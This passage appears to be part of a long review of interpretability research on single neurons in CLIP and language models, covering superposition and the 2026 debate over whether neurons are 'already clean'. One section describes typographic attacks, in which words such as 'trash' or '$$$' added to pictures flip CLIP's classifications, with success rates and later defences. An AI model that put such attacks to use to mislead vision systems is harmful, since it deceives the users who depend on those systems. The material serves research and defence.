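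A neuron's label can also be a poor guide to its role in a particular sum. A neuron that responds mainly to jails helps represent "persecuted", and one that responds mainly to question marks helps represent "curious". Some sums contain troubling associations, such as a neuron for Asian culture in the sum for "pressured".

To check the approximation, the researchers raised the activation of the most important neuron in each sum while CLIP processed a blank image, and the score of the matching emotion word rose. This is the paper's most direct evidence that single neurons affect the output. But they don't report how much the scores rose, whether the scores of other words rose too, or what raising a random neuron's activation does. The layer is close to the output, so raising any neuron with a positive weight for a word should raise that word's score. The check supports the calculated weights,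 but it doesn't show how much CLIP relies on a neuron when processing a real photograph.

### Writing words on pictures

CLIP's ability to read makes it easy to fool. Chelsea Voss, one of the paper's authors, measured how often a written word could change the model's answer. The team added the same text at eight fixed positions to 1,000 ImageNet pictures and classified them with a linear probe. An attack succeeded if the text changed the probe's top answer from another category to the target category.

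| Text added | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Without added text, the probe classified 74.2% of the pictures correctly. Handwritten labels on real objects often worked too.

These attacks show that written words can change CLIP's output, without showing which neurons cause the change. OpenAI described the piggy bank attack as "forcing the finance neuron to fire", and that neuron does respond to both piggy banks and "$$$". However, adding text to a picture changes the activations of many neurons and hides part of the original object, so the text might activate the finance neuron and also cause the wrong answer through other neurons.

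Successful attacks can also be found without identifying a neuron. The team found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for neurons that were sensitive to text, but they found other effective attacks, including "pizza" and "rifle", by trying the short names of ImageNet categories one after another.

Two experiments could test the finance neuron's role in the piggy bank attack. In the first, researchers would leave "$$$" on a picture of a dog but set the neuron to the value it has without the text. If the model then recognized the dog, the attack would depend on the neuron. In the second, they would use the picture without text and raise the neuron to the value it has during the attack, to see whether that alone produces the answer "piggy bank". Goh and colleagues report neither experiment.

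### Where CLIP processes written words

Other researchers have since looked for the parts of CLIP that process writing in pictures. Most of them used transformer versions of CLIP, so their results may not apply to the Spider-Man and Trump neurons, which Goh and colleagues found in a convolutional network in 2021. A transformer version divides the picture into patches and represents each as a token. An extra class token collects information from the patches through attention and becomes the image vector.

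Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested whether CLIP's image network represents a written word in the same way as the thing it names. They gave the network photographs of 365 kinds of scene and pictures of the scenes' written names, then matched each photograph with the name whose representation was most similar. The match was correct for 15.6% of the photographs, against about 0.3% by chance, so the representations overlap.

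CLIP can also read meaningless strings of letters. Given a picture of a random string, it found the matching string among 20,000 about 62% of the time, compared with 76% for real words. It must therefore process spelling to some extent separately from meaning.

Materzyńska and colleagues then tried to remove the spelling by training a matrix that reduces CLIP's 512-number vectors to 256 numbers. The training favoured similar vectors for the same picture with and without a word written on it. On 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, ordinary CLIP identified 49.4% of the objects correctly, and the reduced version identified 77.2%. The reduced version could hardly read, matching pictures of real words with the right text only 1.4% of the time.

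But accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 56.7% to 50.4%. Some of that loss may come from shared representations. If a neuron affects the image vector in the same way for a spider and for the word "spider", removing the word's effect also removes some of the evidence for real spiders. Halving the size of the vectors could also reduce accuracy for other reasons, and Materzyńska and colleagues did not examine single neurons.

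More recent studies have located CLIP's reading of text in images in particular attention heads. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the class token at every layer of several transformer versions of CLIP. Information about the object built up gradually, whereas information about the written word appeared abruptly in the second half of the layers. By the last layer, a probe identified the word more than 99% of the time.

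To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues measured how much of each head's attention went to the part of the picture with text. They went through the heads in order of this score and switched off each one whose removal made the model more resistant to misleading text. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one percentage point. They switched off at most 10.1% of the heads in any model. This raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words by up to 22 percentage points in a test with 100 ImageNet categories, and by up to 31 points on other datasets. They also found that increasing these heads' attention to the picture made the attacks stronger, and reducing it made them weaker.

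Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found the reading heads without using attacked pictures. They trained a sparse dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder, to break down each head's output into features. In some heads, most features fired for pictures of similar-looking things, such as ducks. In the reading heads, most fired for pictures that had little in common except similar text. When Liu and colleagues stopped the class token from collecting information from the patches through the reading heads, average accuracy across five models rose from 45.6% to 82.4% on the labelled photographs that Materzyńska's team had collected, and fell by one point on ordinary pictures. Suppressing a reading head only when its output was unusually large reduced that drop to 0.2 points, but accuracy on the labelled photographs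 then rose only to 76.8%.

These interventions show that particular groups of heads cause much of the confusion, but not which neurons turn the text into a concept. In a transformer, a head can carry the word "trash" to the class token, and neurons in later layers can then respond to it. Text attacks may therefore work through multimodal neurons even though researchers can block the attacks without changing those neurons.

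### Conjoined neurons

Written text may also help explain some of the stranger neurons in the 2021 network. Goh and colleagues found one that responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another that responded to actors and velociraptors. They called these neurons "conjoined" because the subjects are unrelated but have similar names. "Philadelphia", "Philippines" and "Philip" all begin with "Phil", and "actor" differs by one letter from the end of "velociraptor".

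Before calling a neuron polysemantic, researchers need to rule out that it responds to something its subjects have in common. Goh and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for cars and for cats' heads. Feature visualization produced an entire cat's head, including whiskers, as well as the shiny metal of a car, so they concluded that the neuron detected two separate things rather than a resemblance between headlights and cats' eyes. A conjoined neuron is an intermediate case because its subjects share a superficial feature, their spelling, but it also responds to each subject in forms other than text.

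Goh and colleagues suggested several explanations. Early in training, CLIP might have been unable to tell the words apart, and the neuron might have kept both meanings after the model learned the difference. The words might still be hard to distinguish in some pictures, for example in very large type. Combining both meanings in one neuron might be a form of superposition. The similar names could also be a coincidence, since the layer has thousands of neurons and each subject has many features that might overlap with another's.

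They did not test these explanations. Examining the neuron at different stages of training would help test the first one. They also did not raise a conjoined neuron's activation to see whether this increased the scores of captions about both subjects. If it did, a sign that said "Philadelphia" would slightly raise the score of captions about the Philippines, though other neurons could correct the error.

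### Isolating a neuron's effect on the output

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied how neurons influence the image vector, mainly in ViT-B/32, a 12-layer transformer version of CLIP. The neurons they studied are the units in the feed-forward layers between the attention layers, and each one adds to the residual stream.

A neuron's contribution can reach the output in several ways. It can go there directly, but earlier work had found that the direct contributions of feed-forward layers hardly vary between pictures. It can also pass through any combination of later layers. Removing the neuron from the running model measures all these routes together, but other neurons often encode the same concept and later layers can compensate for the loss. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore calculated only the "second-order" effect,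 which goes from the neuron through a later attention head and then straight to the output:

effect = Σ (activation on a patch × attention to that patch) × fixed vector

The sum covers every token and every head in the later layers. The fixed vector depends on the neuron and the head but not on the picture. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on one patch and 1 on another, and a later head gives these patches 0.2 and 0.1 of its attention. The neuron adds 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.7 times the fixed vector through that head. CLIP represents captions in the same space as pictures, so researchers can compare the result directly with words.

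To measure how much these effects matter, the researchers replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in layer 9 with their averages, and accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6%. When they instead replaced the neurons' activations with averages and let the later layers respond, accuracy was 52.3%. Materzyńska and colleagues had measured 57 to 63% for the intact model, depending on the wording of the captions.

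The 29.6% figure shows how much the intact model's answers depend on these contributions. The 52.3% figure better indicates whether the model needs the neurons, because the later layers can adapt to the change as they would in a running model. If removing the whole layer lowers accuracy by only about 5 to 11 points, removing one of its neurons would probably have no detectable effect on overall accuracy. It could still have a large effect on one category or one person, but Gandelsman and colleagues did not measure this.

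Each neuron had a substantial second-order effect on fewer than 2% of pictures. When the team kept the effect only for the pictures where it was largest and replaced it with its average for the rest, accuracy barely changed. A layer has 3,072 neurons, so at 2% each, about 60 neurons per layer would matter for a typical picture.

### What a neuron's effect means in words

A neuron that matters for few pictures may still respond to several things. Gandelsman and colleagues reduced each neuron's effect to a single direction, then used a program to approximate that direction as a weighted sum of caption vectors. The captions came from either the 30,000 most common English words or about 28,000 descriptions of pictures. With 128 words or descriptions per neuron, CLIP's accuracy came close to its original level.

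One neuron's most important words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the pictures it affected most included cars and boats. Another neuron's were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". The researchers concluded that neurons correspond to several, often unrelated concepts.

Their examples are better evidence that neurons have several meanings than that those meanings are unrelated. Cars and yachts are both vehicles, and the words in the second list all fit winter. These groupings resemble the topics that Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's neurons to. A list of 128 words also doesn't mean that a neuron has 128 meanings. Some of the words are near-synonyms, others have negative weights, and a sum of 128 well-chosen words could probably approximate many directions that have no clear meaning.

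The researchers also tested whether these overlaps can make CLIP misclassify images. To make it classify a dog as a deer, for instance, they took the 100 neurons that contributed most to the difference between the two captions and collected the words most strongly associated with those neurons. They removed words that meant "deer", then had one AI model write descriptions of dogs using the remaining words and another generate pictures from the descriptions. On average, CLIP misclassified 22.7 of 100 pictures, compared with 0.3 when the researchers used random neurons. This was their best result, and in four other tests CLIP misclassified between 5.3 and 8.0 pictures in 100.

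The experiment shows that the word lists describe something that influences CLIP's answers. But it can't show that any single neuron caused an error, because it uses 100 neurons at a time and, like the text attacks, changes the whole image.

### The same question in the 2021 type of network

Bu and Gandelsman applied a similar method to RN50x16, a larger convolutional CLIP model, in the layer that Goh and colleagues had studied in a smaller version. The only step between this layer and the output is an attention layer that combines information from different parts of the picture.

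They tested whether each neuron pushes the image vector in a single direction. When they kept only the main direction of every neuron's contribution, ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. Keeping four directions per neuron brought it back to 70.0%. But when they treated each neuron's path through each attention head separately, one direction per path was enough to keep accuracy at 70.7%. A neuron in this network can therefore affect the output differently depending on which head processes its signal.

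A neuron's effect can also be hard to name when its top pictures are clear. One neuron had its largest effects on pictures of routers, but the words that best described its main direction included "Kobe" and "Redmond". The best word for its effect through one attention head was "routers". Such paths from a neuron through a single head were often still polysemantic, although many more paths than neurons had a single clear theme.

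Relatively few paths matter much. Keeping the most important 20% and replacing the others with their averages reduced accuracy by only about five percentage points. Accuracy was nearly 38 points higher when 10% of the paths were kept than when 10% of the neurons were. This comparison favours the paths, because 10% of them could still include at least one path from most of the neurons. But it shows that CLIP does not rely on a small set of neurons for ImageNet as a whole.

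### Single units compared with learned features

Sparse autoencoders are another alternative to single neurons. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained them on several layers of a transformer version of CLIP. They scored each feature by how similar the pictures that activated it looked, giving more weight to stronger activations. They measured similarity with a second image network that had not learned from captions.

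Seventy-one volunteers checked the score by looking at the top 16 pictures for each of two features and choosing the set that seemed more focused on one thing. The majority choice matched the score 79% of the time, and more than 93% of the time when the two features' scores were very different.

The best original unit in each layer scored 0.01, while the best autoencoder feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, even when the autoencoder had no more features than the layer had units. In the last layer, about 90% of the features from an autoencoder of that size scored higher than the original units.

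The original units in this comparison are single positions in the residual stream (or in CLIP's final image vector), and there is little reason to expect them to match concepts. They differ from the neurons in the 2021 network, which output zero for many pictures, so the result is weaker evidence against single neurons than it appears.

The scoring method also puts such units at a disadvantage. It rescales each unit's values from 0 to 1, so a unit whose values vary evenly around a midpoint gives most pictures a weight of about 0.5. Suppose 10 pictures of parrots have a weight of 1 and 990 other pictures have a weight of 0.5. Each pair of pictures counts in proportion to the product of their weights, so the pairs of parrots make up less than 0.04% of the total. If the other 990 pictures had a weight of 0, the pairs of parrots would make up the whole total. The score of 0.01 is therefore weak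 evidence of how the Spider-Man neuron would score. Pach and colleagues did not score any neurons in the network that contains it.

Pach and colleagues tested the causal role of their features more systematically than Goh and colleagues tested CLIP's neurons. LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures, receives its visual input from a CLIP network. They clamped one feature at a time in that network and asked LLaVA to describe a blank white picture in one word. They did this for 1,000 features, without choosing the best ones, and measured how well each answer matched the pictures that most activated the clamped feature.

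Clamping a feature raised the average match from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, pictures matched randomly chosen category names at 0.185 and their correct names at 0.283. Clamping therefore usually moved the answer towards the feature's subject. In another example, raising a pencil feature turned a love poem into a poem about pencils. As with the sentiment neuron, these results show the effect of setting a feature to an extreme value. They don't measure how much the model normally depends on that feature.

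### Removing a person from CLIP

No published study seems to have removed the Trump neuron, or any other neuron for a named person, and measured how well CLIP still recognized that person. The closest result comes from *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (2024), which changed the weights of one layer in a transformer version of CLIP to make it forget a person. After the change, the model no longer matched pictures of Elon Musk with his name, while its matches for other people changed only slightly. The method also worked for other celebrities. This shows that CLIP can rely on some weights to recognize one person that matter little for recognizing others, but it doesn't show that a single neuron was responsible, because the edit covered a whole layer.

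The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run on the 2021 network. Researchers could fix the Trump neuron at its average activation, show CLIP photographs of Trump and other politicians, and have it choose between their names. They would need to compare the result with removing other neurons and random directions from the same layer. They could also check whether CLIP became worse at recognizing Mike Pence, whom the neuron also helps to represent.

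The result would be easier to interpret than one from a similar test in the middle of a transformer, because no later layers of neurons could compensate for the loss. If CLIP still recognized Trump, it would most likely be because other neurons in the same layer also carried enough information about him.

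## Whether neurons with several meanings undermine the single-neuron claim

In the early 2020s, many researchers stopped treating single neurons as the natural parts of a network because they had found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and the theory of superposition made such neurons look unavoidable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had labelled the pictures for the CLIP paper's plots, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread the first evidence. The dispute that followed is mostly about how selective neurons are, and much less about whether a concept depends on one neuron.

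### The cat-and-car neuron

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* (2020). If a collection of images contained as many car fronts as cats, and the neuron fired equally often on both, at most half of its firings would be on cats.

The same paper described a circuit, which is a set of neurons and the connections between them. One neuron detected cars by combining the outputs of earlier neurons for windows, wheels and car bodies. Its strongest connections to the next layer led to several neurons that mainly detected dogs, and that layer had no dedicated car neuron. Olah and colleagues inferred that training had spread the information about cars over the dog neurons so that the network needed fewer neurons, and they called this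 superposition. Cars and dogs rarely fill the same picture, so a later layer could still separate the two signals.

### Three concepts in two units

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks to pass a list of values through a narrow layer and then rebuild the list. When most of the values were usually zero, the networks learned to store more values than the layer had units.

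A small example with three concepts and two units shows how this can work. Each concept has its own pair of numbers:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Lorry | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tulip | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The network stores an input by adding up the rows for the concepts in it. It reads a concept back by multiplying each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that concept's row, adding the products and replacing a negative total with zero. For a picture of a cat, the units hold 1 and 0, so the reading for "cat" is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The totals for "lorry" and "tulip" are both −0.5 and are replaced with zero, so the network recovers the input exactly.

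For a picture of a cat and a lorry, the units hold 0.5 and 0.87, and the network recovers both concepts at half strength. If all three concepts appear together, the rows cancel and the network recovers nothing. The scheme therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, about 1% of the pictures that contain at least one concept contain more than one. That share rises to 57% if each appears in half of all pictures.

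Unit 1 responds to all three concepts, so the label "cat unit" would leave out two of them. Rotating the axes wouldn't help, because two axes can't line up with three directions.

The toy networks show that superposition is possible and can be worthwhile, but not that it explains the cat-and-car neuron. Unlike most real layers, the narrow layer in the main experiments had no activation rule, which is why the units in the example can hold negative numbers. It is more like a transformer's residual stream than the neurons in its feed-forward layers.

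### Labels that failed in language models

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) reported another problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT often shared an obvious theme, but the theme changed when the researchers took the sentences from a different dataset. Each dataset covered only a narrow range of English, so each revealed a different part of what the neuron responded to. The same thing happened with random directions in BERT's activation space. The sentiment neuron may also respond to something other than sentiment in other kinds of text, since Radford and colleagues tested it only on reviews.

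Two projects in 2023 tried to measure how many neurons people or programs could label. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL. These are the labels that Huang and colleagues later tested. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on further text, and each neuron was scored on how closely the predictions matched its real activations. Cammarata recalls that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

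In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic rated how interpretable neurons in a small language model were, on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Features from a sparse autoencoder scored far higher. Researchers began to claim that learned features, rather than neurons, each stand for one concept. One example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

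Both figures depend on the labelling method as well as the neurons. A low score in the study of GPT-2 XL can mean that a neuron has no simple description, or that GPT-4 failed to find one from the passages it was given. The model in the Anthropic study had a single layer, so its neurons could not combine the outputs of earlier neurons, as the car neuron in InceptionV1 does with wheel and window detectors. Neither study is strong evidence about the neurons in later layers of a large model.

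### Circuits made of neurons

If models spread each concept across many neurons, explaining how a model does a task should take many more neurons than learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), using Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights. The model had to choose the right form of a verb. After "The secretaries near the cars", it should prefer "have" to "has".

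For each of four types of sentence, they used 300 pairs of examples to estimate how much every neuron affected the model's preference for the right verb. They took the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit, fixed all the others at their averages and tested the result on 40 new pairs. They measured how much of the preference remained:

faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with nothing) / (preference of the whole model − preference with nothing)

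In the baseline, every neuron is fixed at its average. Suppose the baseline scores the right and wrong verbs equally, the whole model scores the right verb 4 points higher, and the circuit alone scores it 3.8 points higher. The circuit's faithfulness is then 3.8/4, or 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, fixing the circuit's neurons at their averages and letting the rest run. If the right verb's lead falls to 0.2 points, the same formula gives 0.05, so little of the ability lies outside the circuit.

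About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons were enough to come close to the ideal values of 1 and 0. About as many sparse autoencoder features were needed for the same result.

Earlier studies had favoured the features partly because they measured the output of the feed-forward layer, after another set of weights had mixed the neurons together, rather than the neurons themselves. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A more accurate way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap. Pach and colleagues' comparison of units and learned features in CLIP has a similar weakness.

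A small circuit can still be hard to interpret, because the 200 neurons could control the verb while each also responds to a dozen unrelated things in other contexts. But Arora and colleagues also studied questions about the capital of the state that contains a given city, and found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from the city to its state. Changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

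### A second look at the first evidence

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and disputes that InceptionV1 showed superposition. In the worked example above, the network stores three concepts in two units because a later step can read them back out. The 2020 paper assumed that some later neuron did this for cars. Cammarata now reports that nothing in InceptionV1 reads that combination of dog neurons. He considers the connections an ordinary case of neurons building on one another. He also never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

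This is a serious objection to the car circuit, because if no neuron recovers the car, there is no reason to say the dog neurons store it. The objection does not apply to the toy networks, which do recover what they store.

Cammarata has also changed his mind about the cat-and-car neuron. He now thinks it responded to a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. That is hard to reconcile with *Zoom In*, which argues that feature visualizations of the neuron showed whiskers and shiny metal, unless the neuron responded to the V shape at first and to details of both subjects later. Researchers could test this by showing the network plain V shapes, and then cats and cars with the V shape covered. Either way, the neuron would be a poor cat detector,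 because a neuron that fires on any V shape also fires on many things that aren't cats.

The essay's most important evidence comes from retraining the network. Cammarata and his colleagues could easily interpret almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original InceptionV1. The new version had the same size and training data, but used later improvements in network design, which mainly help the later layers learn properly. Cammarata found 99 to 100% of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Superposition is supposed to result from a shortage of neurons, but the new network was no larger than the old one, so a shortage can't be the whole explanation for the old one's confusing neurons.

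He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. If a lack of space forced unrelated concepts to share a neuron, the smallest networks should have had the most neurons that mixed concepts such as cats and cars, but he did not find this.

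Cammarata himself judged which neurons were "easily interpretable", and he has a theory to defend. The CLIP paper's census of 50 neurons had the same weakness. Readers can at least browse the retrained network and check for themselves.

### How a neuron acquires several meanings

Cammarata calls his alternative explanation recursive generalization, in which a neuron first detects one simple pattern during training and then adds related ones, each building on the last. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who hadn't watched this development might miss how the patterns are connected and call the neuron polysemantic.

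He traces the idea to a forgotten subsection of the CLIP paper. CLIP's conjoined neurons, whose subjects share letters in their names, would fit the idea well. He had not yet watched neurons develop during training when the CLIP paper came out, but he has since done so and says the pattern has held up everywhere he has looked.

If a neuron's meanings grew out of one another, as this explanation holds, they should be related more often than chance would produce. Under superposition, where a network combines concepts only because they rarely interfere, knowing one meaning should barely help a researcher predict the others.

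Almost any two subjects have something in common if a researcher looks long enough. For a fair test, a researcher could randomly swap some subjects between the neurons' lists, then ask people who don't know which lists are real how related the subjects in each list are. The record of a neuron's development is better evidence than a link proposed afterwards because it shows the intermediate step, such as "diy", but it is still a set of examples from one researcher.

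Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reaches a similar conclusion about neurons by a different argument ("MLP" is another name for a feed-forward layer). She expects a typical transformer to compress concepts in its residual stream but not in its neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and partly because saving space matters much more in the stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, 32 layers of 14,336 neurons all write to a stream of 4,096 numbers. Linsefors also thinks that correcting the errors from superposition in neurons would probably take more resources than it saved. As further evidence, she cites a method for splitting a model's weights into parts, which yielded fewer active parts in the feed-forward layers than there were neurons.

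These are mainly theoretical reasons for a belief she describes as current, so they are weaker evidence than experiments. But they would explain why a transformer's sentiment direction does not match any single number in the stream, even if many of the neurons that write to the stream are interpretable.

### Counting a neuron's jobs

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" had one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and the team did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

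A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In many recent language models, a feed-forward neuron multiplies two numbers:

activation = gate × content

The gate is either positive or close to zero, while the content can be positive or negative. If the gate is 3, a content of 2 gives an activation of 6, and a content of −2 gives −6. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so it adds 6w in the first case and −6w in the second. Because the two signs push the model in opposite directions, Cammarata counts them separately. CLIP's Trump neuron has only a positive pole, because its network sets negative totals to zero.

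Counting poles makes neurons look more specialised than counting whole neurons would. A neuron that detects legal language when its activation is positive and recipes when it is negative would count as two poles with one main function each. If 90% of poles have one main function and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main function at both poles, and those two functions may differ.

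The figure also depends on how weak an activation researchers count and what they regard as one thing. Cammarata acknowledges this and advises against relying too heavily on the number. For strong activations in the small sets he examined more closely, he puts the share of neurons without arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%. One example is a Titanic neuron whose weaker activations include stories about other voyages and about steam engines. An automated tool had also assigned it some unrelated functions, but the tool had used only the preceding words, and in many of those passages the next word was "boat". He found that such closer checks nearly always revealed a connection. To know whether 90% is too low, researchers would also have to check the neurons the tool had labelled clean, because it may have missed some of their functions.

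Curt Tigges, who led the earlier research on sentiment directions, worked with Cammarata and others at Goodfire on a companion study that tried to count a neuron's functions without relying on whether the texts that activate it look alike. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined strong activations of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, tracing which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used their output. It then grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. Exceptions included a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes.

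The researchers also tested random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, because this comparison had distinguished neurons from such mixtures in image networks. The control matters because a method that sorts activations into groups might find only a few groups in any activations it is given. If neurons are the model's working parts, a random mixture should have more groups than a single neuron, since it would include some from each neuron in the mixture.

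Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron contributes to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by a positive or negative number, so they could translate that vector into words. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Their example of the difference between inputs and outputs is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fires when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", although the neuron would look polysemantic to anyone who saw only these inputs. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

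This neuron has one job when judged by its effect on the next word, but its firing would be a misleading sign that a text is about the Bible, just as the cat-and-car neuron's firing is a misleading sign of a cat. The 1% figure therefore supports a claim about causal role. It does not show that 99% of neurons are selective in the sense that Le and colleagues tested, and it is a share of sampled cases rather than of neurons.

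### Whether a description predicts the neuron

A good label should let someone predict when a neuron will fire. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents investigate neurons and write descriptions, then used a second model to test the descriptions in three ways.

In the first test, the second model predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. Random text makes the test fairly easy, as random ImageNet pictures did for the cat neuron, and a description that is too broad could do almost as well as an exact one. If a neuron rarely fires, most of the passages where the model predicts it will fire could still be false alarms.

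In the second, harder test, the researchers removed a neuron from the running model, which made the model's predictions worse. They then replaced the neuron with activations that the second model had estimated, word by word, from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the reversible damage. A vague description could not do this, because the estimated activations have to be high on the right words and roughly the right strength.

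In the third test, agents used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify what activates a neuron most strongly. Like feature visualization, the test provides little evidence about the neuron's ordinary behaviour.

Goodfire's results mostly concern strong activations, but these include more than a handful of top examples. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons had most of their effect on later layers when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If a neuron processes a million tokens, about 60,000 of its activations fall in those two ranges. A label that fits all of them would be far better supported than one based on the 60 strongest pictures.

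In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts these results depend on. One purpose of studying a model's neurons is to anticipate harmful behaviour in untried situations, and descriptions that work on familiar text may be of little use for that. testingthewaters suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules, instructions that companies give their models, and puzzles whose pattern the model can learn only from the prompt. The user also proposes comparing a neuron-based explanation with what someone could predict just by reading the prompt.

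Bolukbasi and colleagues found something similar in BERT, where a label worked on one dataset and failed on another. The 10 billion tokens in the Goodfire study are much more varied than a set of film reviews, so the illusion should be weaker. But even a large collection of ordinary text can contain very few examples of the unusual kinds the post lists, and an average over the whole collection would not reveal a failure on them.

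### More neurons at work in larger models

The other main result in the Goodfire study is that most activations have little effect on the model's predictions. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its feed-forward neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%.

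In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026) checked whether this holds for other models. They measured how many neurons each of 23 models, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion weights, had to keep for each token to stay within the same rise in loss. Seventeen of the models were "dense", meaning they use all their neurons for every token. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

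| Family | Weights, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their total number rose 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.3 million. Even in the best case, accounting for one word from the largest model would require considering 286,000 neurons.

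The group also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% was favourable to the model, because it left out one expert that is always on and that Goodfire had left untouched. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may seem selective partly because of the router, which sends each token to its experts. A neuron in an expert that receives mostly computer code will seem to respond only to code. In two such models, the group sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

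These results weaken the claim that neurons make a model easy to understand, but they don't contradict the claim that each neuron has one main function. A model could use 286,000 neurons for a word, and each could still have a clear label. inneratom-ai plans a separate study in which people label neurons, to test the 90% figure.

Other critics objected mainly to what the findings mean for whole models. According to the summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.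 IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) describes his view more strongly, saying that he "disputes" the claim. Potts's objection was fairer in October than it is now, because the November studies contain the kind of measurements that the essay mostly lacked. Cammarata has said that some people took the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

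### One job, many neurons

A neuron can encode only one concept while many other neurons encode the same one. If a separate group of 20 neurons encoded each concept in a model, the model would have no polysemantic neurons and could pass every test in the Goodfire essay, but no concept would depend on a single neuron.

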